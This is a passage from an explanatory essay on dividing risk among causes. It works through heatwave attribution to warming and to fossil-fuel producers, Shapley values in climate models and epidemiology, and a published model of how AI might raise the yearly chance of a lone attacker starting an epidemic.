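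So warming produced most of the risk and little of the heat. Otto and colleagues call their figures illustrative, partly because the model ran 3 °C too hot and they had to correct for it. The pattern itself doesn't depend on those figures. In an invented region, July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and warming moves the whole curve up by 1 °C:

| Heatwave threshold, above the old average | Share of the extra heat due to warming | Share of the risk due to warming |
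|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 33% | 58% |
| 5 °C | 20% | 73% |
| 7 °C | 14% | 83% |

In more extreme heatwaves, warming accounts for a smaller share of the heat but a larger share of the risk. The share of risk grows because a bell curve is thin at its edge, so a small shift multiplies the number of years that pass a high threshold.

Researchers also disagreed about whether western Russia had warmed. Dole and colleagues found no rise in July temperatures there, which would mean there was no trend to make records more frequent. In *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), a blog post about their paper, Rahmstorf and Coumou attribute this finding to a correction in the data. The correction is meant to remove the extra heat that a growing city produces, but it lowers Moscow's trend by 1.8 °C in every month, although the extra heat occurs mostly in winter. Without the correction, the data show a summer warming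 trend of about 1.7 °C since 1880. Rahmstorf and Coumou also cite satellite measurements showing that a large area around Moscow warmed by 1.4 °C between 1979 and 2009. Otto and colleagues found a warming trend in the region too, using data from 1950 onwards. On this point Rahmstorf and Coumou seem to have the better case, at least for recent decades.

Their 80 percent compares Moscow with a Moscow that had not warmed, whatever the cause of the warming, so it still isn't the share due to people. Otto and colleagues therefore call it only a partial attribution. Their own baseline is the 1960s, when people had already warmed the climate somewhat, so the two baselines differ as much as those used for AI.

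Forecasts of biological risk usually concern a threshold as well, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.4 percent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, and that AI adds a 0.6 percent chance of one that kills 200,000. AI then accounts for 60 percent of the probability of passing the threshold, but only 23 percent of the deaths expected per year (1,200 of 5,200).

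### Necessary but not sufficient

In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015), Hannart, Pearl and colleagues argue that people also misunderstand each other about heatwaves because "cause" has two meanings. Some people mean that the heatwave would not have happened without the warming, while others mean that the warming was enough to produce it.

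A separate probability measures each. The probability of necessity is the probability that an event would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the event would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred. If the cause never prevents the event, and nothing influences both of them, then

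probability of necessity = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀).

The probability of necessity equals the fraction of attributable risk. But if the cause sometimes prevents the event, the formulas give only minimum values.

Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometre away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a shot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting somebody, and without it the chance of a stray bullet hitting anyone there is 1 in 100 million. The probability of necessity is then 99.99 percent, because the victim would almost certainly have been unharmed without the shot. The probability of sufficiency is about 0.01 percent, because such a shot nearly always misses, but a court would still find the shooter responsible.

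For the 2003 heatwave, they choose values from the ranges that Stott and his co-authors found. Such a summer occurs once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it, so *p*₀ is 0.0008 and *p*₁ is 0.008. The probability of necessity is 90 percent and the probability of sufficiency is 0.72 percent. Emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave but almost certainly not sufficient to cause one in that particular year.

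The answer changes if the event is at least one such summer in 200 years. Its probability is about 15 percent without human influence and 80 percent with it, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both come to roughly 80 percent. (The calculation assumes a constant climate over the 200 years, which Hannart and colleagues say is unrealistic. They expect a more realistic version to lower both figures, particularly the one for sufficiency.)

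Hannart and colleagues use the distinction to answer an objection from the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth and others, who argue that nobody can attribute a single weather event to carbon dioxide because any such event has many causes. They reply that the objection requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, which is too strict. The shot would not count as a cause of the injury by that standard either.

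In the earlier example of biological risk, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 1 percent with AI and 0.4 percent without it, so AI's probability of necessity is 60 percent and its probability of sufficiency is 0.6 percent. "60 percent of the risk is due to AI" means that if an epidemic happens, it probably would not have happened without AI, though someone might take it to mean that AI will probably cause an epidemic. Hannart and colleagues think courts need only the probability of necessity, because they judge harm that has already occurred. Policymakers need both, because the probability of necessity bears on what they would gain by removing a cause, and the probability of sufficiency bears on what they risk by leaving it in place.

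### From heatwaves to fossil fuel companies

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, extended the analysis from warming to the companies and states whose emissions contributed to it. They took 226 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database and kept the 213 that passed their statistical checks. The database has large gaps, with only nine heatwaves from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

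For each heatwave, Quilcaille and colleagues fitted a curve relating the local temperature to the global average. They used it to estimate the probability of equal or greater heat in the year of the event and in the climate of 1850–1900. Warming had made all 213 heatwaves more likely. Compared with 1850–1900, the median heatwave of 2000–2009 was about 20 times as likely, and the median heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times as likely. Warming made 55 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely, and the researchers call these virtually impossible without climate change. The count of 55 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 158.

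Ratios this large depend heavily on how researchers define the event. For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, an earlier study found that warming had made the event at least 150 times more likely, whereas Quilcaille and colleagues estimate more than 10,000 times, with a lower bound of seven. Their study averaged temperatures over the area and dates in the disaster report, while others had looked at the most extreme temperatures. The fractions of attributable risk are much closer together: 99.3 percent for a ratio of 150, 99.99 percent for 10,000 and 86 percent for seven. The fraction can't exceed 100 percent, so it hardly distinguishes a 150-fold increase from a 10,000-fold one.

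Next they considered 180 "carbon majors", large producers of fossil fuels and cement, including ExxonMobil, Saudi Aramco and the former Soviet Union. They ran a simplified climate model with all emissions, then reran it without each producer's carbon dioxide and methane in turn. The drop in temperature is that producer's contribution, a but-for difference in degrees. Of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023, they traced 0.67 °C to the 180 producers, including 0.33 °C to the largest 14. The remaining 0.63 °C comes from other emitters, farming, changes in land use and other gases.

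These figures omit the particles that burning fossil fuels releases, some of which cool the climate. Quilcaille and colleagues say that including them would reduce the contribution of fossil fuels as a whole by about 10 percent. They could not divide this cooling among companies, because it depends on where people burn the fuel and what filters they use.

### Degrees add up, but heatwaves don't

The emitters' contributions in degrees nearly add up to the total, because warming is almost proportional to total emissions and, in the statistical model, the temperature of each heatwave rises linearly with global temperature. Warming added a median of 1.68 °C to the heatwaves of 2010–2019. The largest 14 producers account for 0.47 °C of this and the other 166 for 0.38 °C, which leaves about half for everyone else.

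The probability of a heatwave doesn't rise linearly with warming. If two producers each cause half of the warming, a heatwave might have a yearly chance of 0.1 percent without either producer, 1 percent with one and 10 percent with both. Removing one producer lowers the chance by 9 percentage points, so the two but-for differences add up to 18 points, although the total increase is only 9.9. Adding one producer when the other is absent raises the chance by 0.9 points, so the two added-first contributions add up to 1.8.

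Quilcaille and colleagues calculate both quantities for every producer. They call the but-for difference "All-But-One" and the added-first contribution "Add-One-to-None". They use the average of the two because they reason that the true physical contribution should lie between them. In the example, the average is 4.95 points each, which adds up to exactly 9.9.

With two causes, this average splits the interaction term equally and always gives the right total. With more causes, the total can be wrong because the method ignores cases where a producer joins some but not all of the others. If ten equal producers were responsible for the same rise from 0.1 to 10 percent, each multiplying the chance by about 1.58, their averages would add up to nearly 19 points instead of 9.9. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it averages over every order in which the producers could be added. Quilcaille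 and colleagues checked their totals and removed the only heatwave that fell outside the uncertainty range, which was in Cyprus. This check is reassuring about the totals but doesn't strongly test each producer's part, because the uncertainty ranges for very rare events are wide.

They found that individual producers made between 16 and 53 of the virtually impossible heatwaves possible. The figure was 16 for Elgaugol, a small coal company, and 53 for the former Soviet Union. Tandon (2025) reports in *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 ‘more intense’ heatwaves*, for Carbon Brief, that Saudi Aramco's figure was 51.

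These counts overlap heavily. Only 55 heatwaves in the data were virtually impossible without warming, so at least 49 of them must be in both the Soviet Union's count and Saudi Aramco's. If each of the 180 producers enabled at least 16, the counts add up to at least 2,880. They can't be used to divide the 55 heatwaves among the producers.

Quilcaille and colleagues' claim that each producer's emissions would have been enough by themselves is also doubtful, because half of the average they use comes from the All-But-One calculation, in which everyone else has already warmed the planet. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues again call the individual contributions "sufficient" in a 2026 conference abstract with the same title.

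In an invented example, a heatwave had a one in a billion chance before industrialisation and now has a 1 percent chance. Removing a small producer would lower the present chance by one part in 500, from 1 percent to 0.998 percent. Adding the same producer to the old climate would raise the old chance by one part in 500. The average of these two changes is 0.001 percentage points, which is 10,000 times the original chance. By the published method, the producer made the heatwave about 10,000 times as likely, although adding it alone to the old climate would have made the heatwave only 1.002 times as likely.

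A very small original probability can therefore make almost any contribution look decisive. Similarly, if forecasters thought some kind of biological attack was virtually impossible without AI, a minor chatbot might seem to have made it thousands of times as likely, even though the chatbot would have had no effect without better models and a laboratory.

### Leaving out one company

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, use only the but-for difference because they want a figure that fits the courts' but-for test. They compare the actual world with one in which a single company never emitted, and estimate the difference in economic losses.

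The calculation has three stages. First, a simple climate model gives a company's effect on global temperature, which for Chevron is about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020. Statistical relationships from 80 simulations with larger models are then used to calculate how much this warms the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, a damage function based on past economic data converts the extra heat into lost income. In tropical regions, each extra degree on the hottest days cuts economic growth by more than one percentage point, and the economy recovers after two or three years. The estimated cost to the world of the heat due to 111 carbon majors is $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The estimate for Chevron is between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion.

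Callahan and Mankin object to using the fraction of attributable risk for losses like these. Under an early proposal for climate liability, if warming had tripled the risk of a flood, emitters would pay for two thirds of the damage, each in proportion to its contribution to the warming. But damage often depends on an event's severity rather than its likelihood. For example, warming accounted for 67 percent of the risk of the Russian heatwave, but if losses had risen in proportion to the extra heat, it would have accounted for less than 20 percent of the losses.

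They also object to dividing losses in proportion to emissions, since a tonne of carbon dioxide can do more harm at some times than at others. In their model, warming makes hot days hotter and also raises the cost of each extra degree, so damage can grow faster than warming and the but-for differences can overlap. Suppose damage grew with the square of warming and two companies had caused all the warming in equal parts. Removing either company would halve the warming and leave a quarter of the damage, so each would have a but-for share of 75 percent. A court that ordered both to pay these shares would collect 150 percent of the losses.

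Leaving out one company works better for losses that vary in size than for all-or-nothing injuries such as death. Without Chevron's emissions, nearly every heatwave would still have happened, but a few hundredths of a degree cooler. The family of someone who died in one could rarely show that Chevron's emissions more likely than not made the difference. Yet many small changes in risk can add up to whole deaths. Tandon cites work by Rupert Stuart-Smith, a specialist in climate science and law, which found that the emissions of each of the six largest corporate emitters cause one heat-related death in Zurich every summer. It might still be impossible to identify which deaths those were.

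Fossil fuel companies have argued in court that the people suing them can't link their injuries to any one company's emissions. Callahan and Mankin answer that science is no longer the obstacle, although they leave the question of liability to the courts. They acknowledge that their present estimates cover only extreme heat, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025). The method could therefore help Multnomah County in Oregon, which is suing oil companies over the 2021 heatwave, but people in North Carolina could not readily use it for the damage from Hurricane Helene.

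### The Brazilian Proposal

Governments had argued about how to divide warming among emitters long before anyone calculated Chevron's share. In 1997, during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, Brazil proposed that each industrialised country's emission target should depend on how much it had contributed to the rise in temperature. In 2005 the climate scientists Cathy Trudinger and Ian Enting compared ways of calculating such contributions when the effects of emissions are not linear. Quilcaille and colleagues cite that work for the method of removing one emitter at a time, which they call residual attribution.

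Warming is hard to divide among emitters partly because the warming effect of carbon dioxide depends roughly on the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra tonne in the air has a little less effect than the one before. Suppose two groups of countries each added 70 parts per million, raising the concentration from 280 to 420. Removing either group's emissions would reduce the warming effect by 45 percent, so the but-for shares add up to 90 percent. Whichever group is added first accounts for 55 percent, so the added-first shares add up to 110 percent. The interaction term is negative, whereas it was positive for the probability of a heatwave. Counting the groups in historical order would attribute 55 percent of the effect to the countries that industrialised first, even though both groups added the same amount of gas.

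In practice another effect largely offsets this one. As emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller fraction of what people emit, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. Total warming therefore stays close to proportional to total emissions, and the choice of method matters less for dividing up degrees of warming than for dividing up heatwaves or dollars of damage.

### Who counts as the emitter

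Even an exact division of warming among companies depends on a decision about which emissions count as theirs. Quilcaille and colleagues assign each producer the emissions from its whole value chain, including those from customers who burn its fuel. They describe this as a modelling choice and note that other studies assign emissions to countries or individuals. Insurance Journal (2025) points out that Callahan and Mankin's method can estimate the harm from an oil company, a country or a private plane. If a Saudi company extracts oil and a German driver burns it, the same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in the accounts of the company, Germany and the driver. Quilcaille told Tandon that his role as a scientist was to inform governments and courts, not to assign responsibility.

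Scientists can compare two oil companies' contributions to warming because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company's oil it came from. But they can't use a climate model to divide one tonne between the company that extracted the oil and the driver who burned it, because both were necessary to emit it. Similarly, an attack might require both an AI's advice and made-to-order DNA.

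## Fourteen causes in a climate model: the Shapley value

The Shapley value divides an effect among its causes so that the shares always add up to the whole effect, however many causes there are. The method that Quilcaille and colleagues used for fossil fuel producers doesn't guarantee this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the calculation in 1953 as a way to divide what players in a game win together, and researchers now use it for causes too.

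Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, gives a small example with three causes, which we can call A, B and C. Separately they raise some outcome by 1, 2 and 3 units. A and B together raise it by 4, A and C by 5, B and C by 6, and all three by 10. To find the shares, add the causes one at a time, record what each one adds, and do this for every possible order:

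| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

The averages in the bottom row are the Shapley values. They add up to 10 because every row above them does. The but-for differences are 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 15, and the added-first contributions add up to 6. Averaging those two measures for each cause, as Quilcaille and colleagues did for each producer, gives a total of 10.5.

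A adds 4 units whenever it comes last, whether B or C came first, so the calculation can treat those two orders together. Write *n* for the number of causes, *S* for a set of causes that doesn't include cause *i*, |*S*| for the number of causes in that set, and *v*(*S*) for the rise in the outcome when only those causes are present. Then

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − 1 − |*S*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

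where the sum covers every such set, including the empty one, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in *S* come before *i*. For A, the formula gives (1/3 × 1) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/3 × 4), or 2.33.

Dividing each interaction term equally among its causes gives the same answer. A and B produce 4 units together but only 1 and 2 separately, so their interaction term is 1, and so are the terms for the other two pairs. The separate effects and the pair terms add up to 9 of the 10 units, and the last unit appears only when all three causes are present. A's share is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 2.33. The two methods agree because an interaction term appears when the last of its causes is added, and each of those causes is last equally often across all the possible orders.

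### Four conditions

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. Shapley stated them for players, but they also make sense for causes.

The shares must add up to the whole change that the causes produce together, which excludes any risk that exists without them. Two causes must get equal shares if they would add the same amount to every combination of the others, regardless of other differences, such as which came first or whether anybody was to blame. A cause that never changes the outcome must get nothing. Two of the rules that Luo and colleagues apply to asbestos break this last condition because they give asbestos a share of cancers that needed only smoking.

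The remaining condition, additivity, applies to outcomes that are sums. If an analyst divides each of two countries' expected deaths from epidemics among the causes, then adds up each cause's amounts, she must get the same result as dividing the total. The chance of at least one epidemic is not the sum of the chances in each country, so she couldn't divide that chance country by country and add the results.

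Kargin (2018) points out in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* that dropping any one of the conditions allows infinitely many other rules. The but-for difference, for example, meets every condition except that the shares add up to the whole. Counting causes in a fixed order, such as the order in which people invented them, fails only on equal treatment. Dividing the total equally among all the causes that ever make a difference, which would give A, B and C 3.33 units each, fails only on additivity. So the proof that the Shapley value is unique should persuade only people who already want all four conditions.

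Additivity also explains why, in the Telemark data, the Shapley value gives smoking and asbestos the same shares as the active-only rule of Luo and colleagues. With two causes there are only two orders. Smoking adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk of lung cancer if it comes first and 3.84 if it comes second. The average, 2.335 points, is 51.77 percent of the total risk of 4.51 percent, which is exactly smoking's share under the active-only rule.

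Their rule applies the Shapley value to one patient at a time. Because the Shapley value is additive, averaging the patients' shares gives the same answer as dividing the average risk among the causes. That average depends only on the four numbers in the table, so the active-only shares didn't depend on the unknown mix of cases.

### A threshold of 2 degrees

Jansma tested the method on FaIR, a simple, fast climate model, using a scenario with very high emissions up to 2100. The 14 factors were carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and 11 others, including ozone, aircraft contrails, changes in land use, volcanoes and particles in the air. Each factor could either follow the scenario or stay at its 1750 level. Jansma ran the model for all 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations.

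The outcome was the number of degree-years above 2 °C of warming. A year 3.5 °C warmer than the baseline contributes 1.5 degree-years, and a year 1.9 °C warmer contributes none. With all 14 factors present, the total by 2100 was 141.30 degree-years. The totals for each factor alone added up to 108.85. The other 32.45 degree-years, or 23 percent, came from interactions.

Most of the interaction probably comes from the threshold. Methane alone would warm the planet by much less than 2 °C, so it would add no degree-years. But once carbon dioxide has pushed the temperature above 2 °C, all of methane's extra warming counts.

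Carbon dioxide's Shapley value is 126.81 degree-years and methane's is 17.45. Their sum, 144.26, is more than the total, so the values for the other twelve factors add up to −2.96. At least one of these is negative because some factors cool the planet. Particles that reflect sunlight, for example, reduce the number of degree-years when the planet is above the threshold and make no difference when it is below. Their average contribution is therefore negative, so the values for the warming factors add up to more than 100 percent of the total.

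Carbon dioxide is almost certainly the only one of the 14 factors strong enough to push warming past 2 °C on its own. If so, the 108.85 degree-years of separate effects are all due to carbon dioxide, and the 32.45 degree-years from interactions divide into 17.96 for carbon dioxide, 17.45 for methane and −2.96 for the other 12 factors combined.

For example, suppose that in an invented year carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, methane warms it by 0.5 °C and reflective particles cool it by 0.5 °C. Carbon dioxide alone exceeds the threshold by 1 degree, and neither of the others does alone. Adding methane to carbon dioxide raises the excess to 1.5 degrees, an interaction of 0.5. Adding particles to carbon dioxide lowers the excess to 0.5, an interaction of −0.5. When each pair splits its interaction equally, carbon dioxide gets 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1, methane gets 0.25 and the particles get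 −0.25. These values add up to 1 degree, which is the excess with all three present. But removing methane would lower the excess by 0.5 degrees, twice methane's share.

Jansma's main result is that two methods climate scientists used to divide a model's response among several factors always agree. One method averaged each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added, and the other split each interaction equally among the factors involved. In 2021 Lunt and colleagues showed that the methods agree for up to four factors and conjectured that they agree for any number. Jansma confirmed this by recognising both methods as forms of the Shapley value, which game theorists had long known to be equivalent.

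The identification also reduces the number of model runs needed for large problems, because statisticians already know how to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With 25 random orders, Jansma typically needed 292 runs instead of 16,384, and the largest error for any factor was typically 4.76 degree-years. With 50 orders, drawn in pairs with one the reverse of the other, 546 runs reduced that error to 0.52 degree-years. Dividing biological risk among 14 causes in this way would mean getting most of the numbers from experts, and 292 estimates would be a lot to ask of them.

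### Dividing disease among risk factors

In 1995 Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed the average attributable fraction, the epidemiologists' version of the Shapley value, which is calculated by removing risk factors from a population one at a time instead of adding them. The averages are the same either way, because each order of removal is an order of addition in reverse.

*Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) calculated these averages for chronic cough in a random sample of 4,270 people from Hordaland in Norway. Smoking accounted for 35.0 percent of cases, urban or rural residence for 12.7 percent, and dust or gas at work for 12.5 percent. Together the three accounted for 60.2 percent. The confidence intervals are wide, from 25 to 45 percent for smoking.

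Kargin suggests reporting how much a cause's contribution varies with the order. The example is a 1997 study of heart attacks, in which Land and Gefeller divided a 77 percent reduction among smoking and three types of abnormal cholesterol. Smoking's Shapley value was 21 percent, but its contribution had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across the orders. Kargin uses this spread to test whether the shares are statistically significant, which seems wrong, because the spread comes from interactions between the causes and would not shrink if the study had more patients. The spread is still useful as a description, because it shows that 21 percent is an average of quite different numbers.

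*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) calls average attributable fractions the most convincing way to get shares that add up. Fuchs and Berger object that these averages, like ordinary attributable fractions, do not show what proportion of cases each exposure caused. Both claims can be true. In the Telemark data, smoking's Shapley value is 52 percent of the lung cancers among men with both exposures, although 85 percent of those cancers would not have occurred without smoking. The Shapley value is lower because it assigns half of the interaction between the two exposures to asbestos.

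### Equal splits and longer lists

The Shapley value splits an interaction equally among the causes involved, though nothing about lungs or the atmosphere requires this. In Lewontin's example, it would credit half the wall to the man who mixes the mortar and half to the man who lays the bricks, since neither could have built any of it alone. The calculation doesn't compare mortar with bricks, so the split would be the same if one man had worked for an hour and the other for a week.

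A defender of the equal split can reply that it uses only the information in the table. Anyone who wants a different split has to add something else, such as hours worked or negligence, and defend that choice openly. This is a good reason to start from equal shares when people have already agreed to divide something, but it doesn't show that each cause produced half of the wall.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. If *n* causes are all strictly necessary, whichever is added last produces the entire effect. Each is last in 1/*n* of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/*n*. An analyst can therefore reduce one cause's share by splitting the others into more necessary causes.

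More detail can also have the opposite effect. Suppose an explosion needs a gas leak and a spark, so each gets half. If the spark needed a worn switch, mains electricity and someone to press the switch, listing these separately lowers the leak's share to a quarter. If instead three appliances were sparking and any one of them would have been enough, listing them separately raises the leak's share to three quarters, because the leak adds the whole effect unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Under all three descriptions, the leak's but-for difference is 100 percent.

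Published figures for stroke may show the same effect. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) attributes 88.6 percent of ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked blood vessel) to ten risk factors. Smoking's share is 6.4 percent. In Ferguson and O'Connell's example, which includes only smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes, smoking's share is 10.1 percent. The two analyses differ in other ways, but a longer list would tend to lower smoking's share because, on average, more factors are removed before smoking, leaving fewer strokes to prevent.

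In Jansma's climate experiment, methane and the water vapour it produces high in the atmosphere are separate factors, so methane's 17.45 degree-years leave out some warming that could reasonably be attributed to methane. Merging the two factors would change methane's value and could also change carbon dioxide's, because the three can interact.

To divide a bill, the list could have one entry for each party that made its own decision. This is less arbitrary than listing whatever causes come to mind, but if two companies merged, every other company's share could change even though nobody had emitted or sold anything different. Another solution is to group the causes and count only the orders in which each group's members arrive one right after another. The gas leak would then keep its half no matter how many parts the spark was split into, but someone would still have to choose the groups.

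### Worlds that could not exist

Half of the 16,384 runs have no carbon dioxide beyond its level in 1750, and many of these still include the soot and other particles that people release when they burn coal and oil. Some runs include the water vapour that methane produces but not the methane itself. FaIR can calculate a temperature for these combinations because the user sets each factor separately, but they could never have occurred. It is odd for a share of real warming to depend on them.

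A but-for comparison also needs an imaginary world, and climate scientists imagined 2003 without human emissions. That world is physically possible, and we know roughly what it would have been like. The Shapley value needs many more imaginary worlds, and some are much harder to describe. For biological risk, one would be a world with today's AI models for biology but no biotechnology. People trained those models on data from sequencing machines, so it is unclear what the models would be like without the machines.

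Ferguson and colleagues (2016) suggest giving more weight to plausible orders. They write that if the causes could be removed in only one order, that order would give the correct division. This seems sensible for a government that will certainly regulate one thing before another. But weighting the orders means giving up equal treatment, and with it the argument that the Shapley value is the only acceptable rule. Two people who weight the orders differently will get different shares from the same table.

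### Should shares of credit guide choices?

Some people think the Shapley value should also help them decide what to do. In 2019, Sempere started a debate among effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, by arguing that they should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their but-for difference. He continued the debate in *shapley values ii* (Sempere, 2020).

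His argument was about coordination. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and would produce 15 units of benefit. Two other projects cost $1,000 each and would produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both pay for the large project, each can claim a but-for difference of 15, because the project would fail if either withdrew. Switching to a small project would give each a difference of only 10, so neither has a reason to switch. Yet they could have produced 20 units by funding the two small projects. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so maximising Shapley values would have led them to the better result.

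Critics replied with an older argument from moral philosophy. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each person who helps to produce a benefit is responsible for a fraction of it. He thinks people should consider what difference their own act would make. Suppose Bob has already paid for the large project and can't get his money back. Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a small project and produce 10. Under a simple use of the Shapley value, she would get credit for only 7.5 of the 15 units, so she would wrongly choose the small project.

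In a more extreme example, a donor can give $5,000 to a charity that would use it to save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 percent certain to pay if she doesn't. Or she can give it to a second charity to save one life that nobody else would pay to save. Half the credit for three lives is 1.5 lives, which is more than the one life she would get credit for at the second charity. But her money would save an expected 0.003 extra lives at the first charity and one at the second.

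The defenders' best answer is that these examples misapply the method, which should divide credit only among people whose decisions are still open. Once Bob has paid, his payment belongs in the baseline. Alice is then the only cause left, and her Shapley value is the full 15. Defenders add that decisions are still open in much of philanthropy, where large funders give every year and respond to what others do. If each treats the other's donation as certain, both may wait for the other to pay.

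This answer meets the objection raised by the examples, but it also removes much of the reason for using the Shapley value. To apply the value this way, Alice must work out which decisions are fixed and how Bob will respond to hers. Once she knows that, she can compare the outcomes directly. If she and Bob can talk, they can see that 20 is more than 15 without dividing the credit between them.

Parfit also has an answer for cases in which the but-for difference seems to excuse everybody. Suppose ten people each publish a copy of the same dangerous AI model, and one copy is enough to do all the damage. The damage would still have happened if any one of them had not published. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage. Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself, so we can blame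 all ten people without dividing the damage among them.

The critics seem to be right that Shapley values are a poor guide to choices. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on the other side, calls the Shapley value indisputably correct for thinking about cooperation and warns that donors who get this wrong may overcount their own contribution. Donors do overcount when they add up their but-for differences and announce the total as lives saved, but they can avoid this by not adding the differences up. One defender of Shapley values later conceded that they were the wrong tool for deciding what to fund. A regulator who used them to judge a ban would make a worse mistake, because when two causes are both necessary for a harm, each has a Shapley value of 50 percent, although banning either would prevent all of the harm.

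The method is more useful for dividing credit after the event. Sempere describes ways to calculate Shapley values for forecasters in a tournament or prediction market, where several people jointly improve a prediction and the organisers might have a fixed prize to divide. He considers the method imperfect even for this purpose. He outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing value among contributors, which he compares to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems. He suggests that if every rule must violate some reasonable condition, people should think about which conditions they are most willing to give up.

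## A risk model of a lone attacker, divided by each method

Two of the four cells for biological risk have published estimates, at least for one kind of attack. In 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a model of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He estimates a baseline chance of 0.15 percent, rising to 1.05 percent if AI reaches two levels of ability that he defines. Nobody has estimated the other two cells, which describe worlds without modern biotechnology, so dividing his figure between AI and biotechnology requires inventing some numbers.

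### Six quantities multiplied together

Righetti starts with the number of people who could afford to make an attempt. He multiplies it by the proportion able to do the laboratory work, the proportion of those who would get past all the other obstacles, and the proportion who would try in a given year. He then multiplies by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. He makes separate estimates for three groups. Where a cell below has two figures, the second is for the scenario with better AI.

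| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
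| Yearly risk from this group | 0.12%, 0.24% | 0.03%, 0.69% | 0.01%, 0.21% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. Its totals are 0.16 and 1.14 percent, a little higher than the 0.15 and 1.05 percent Righetti got from simulations in which he varied all the inputs.

He defines the scenario by the results of two future studies. In one, AI raises the proportion of graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. In the other, a panel of judges rates plans that people make with AI's help as satisfactory. The 1.05 percent is therefore the risk if AI gives that much help, but the Active Site trial found no such gain from mid-2025 models.

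Some of the changes between the two columns are his guesses about side effects. He doubled the proportion of non-PhDs who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. He did not change the figure for other obstacles, even though the scenario includes better planning. AI's help should raise that figure, but the people who reach this stage would be less exceptional than before, and he assumed the two effects roughly cancel.

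AI's but-for share is 50 percent for the PhDs, whose risk doubles, and about 95 percent for everyone else. PhDs account for three quarters of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk with better AI.

Righetti's 90 percent ranges are very wide: 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the baseline and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with better AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 percent for the baseline and 0.6 percent with better AI, and the experts' alone were 0.2 and 0.6 percent. The reviewers had read his reasoning first, so their rough agreement with him is weaker support than if they had not.

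### A comparison with no variable for biotechnology

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives a general form for this kind of comparison. It describes a risk by a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and pairs each scenario with a version in which the attacker also uses AI. AI adds to the risk if the probability multiplied by the consequence is higher in the version with AI.

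Walsh's worked example uses an OpenAI test in which 50 people with a chatbot and the internet, and 50 with only the internet, wrote answers to five planning tasks. He treated the accuracy of the answers as the chance of success at each of five steps and multiplied the five chances together, which gave 0.5 percent without the chatbot and 1.7 percent with it. He assumed 100,000 deaths from a successful attack with or without AI, so the expected deaths are 500 without AI and 1,700 with it, and AI adds 1,200.

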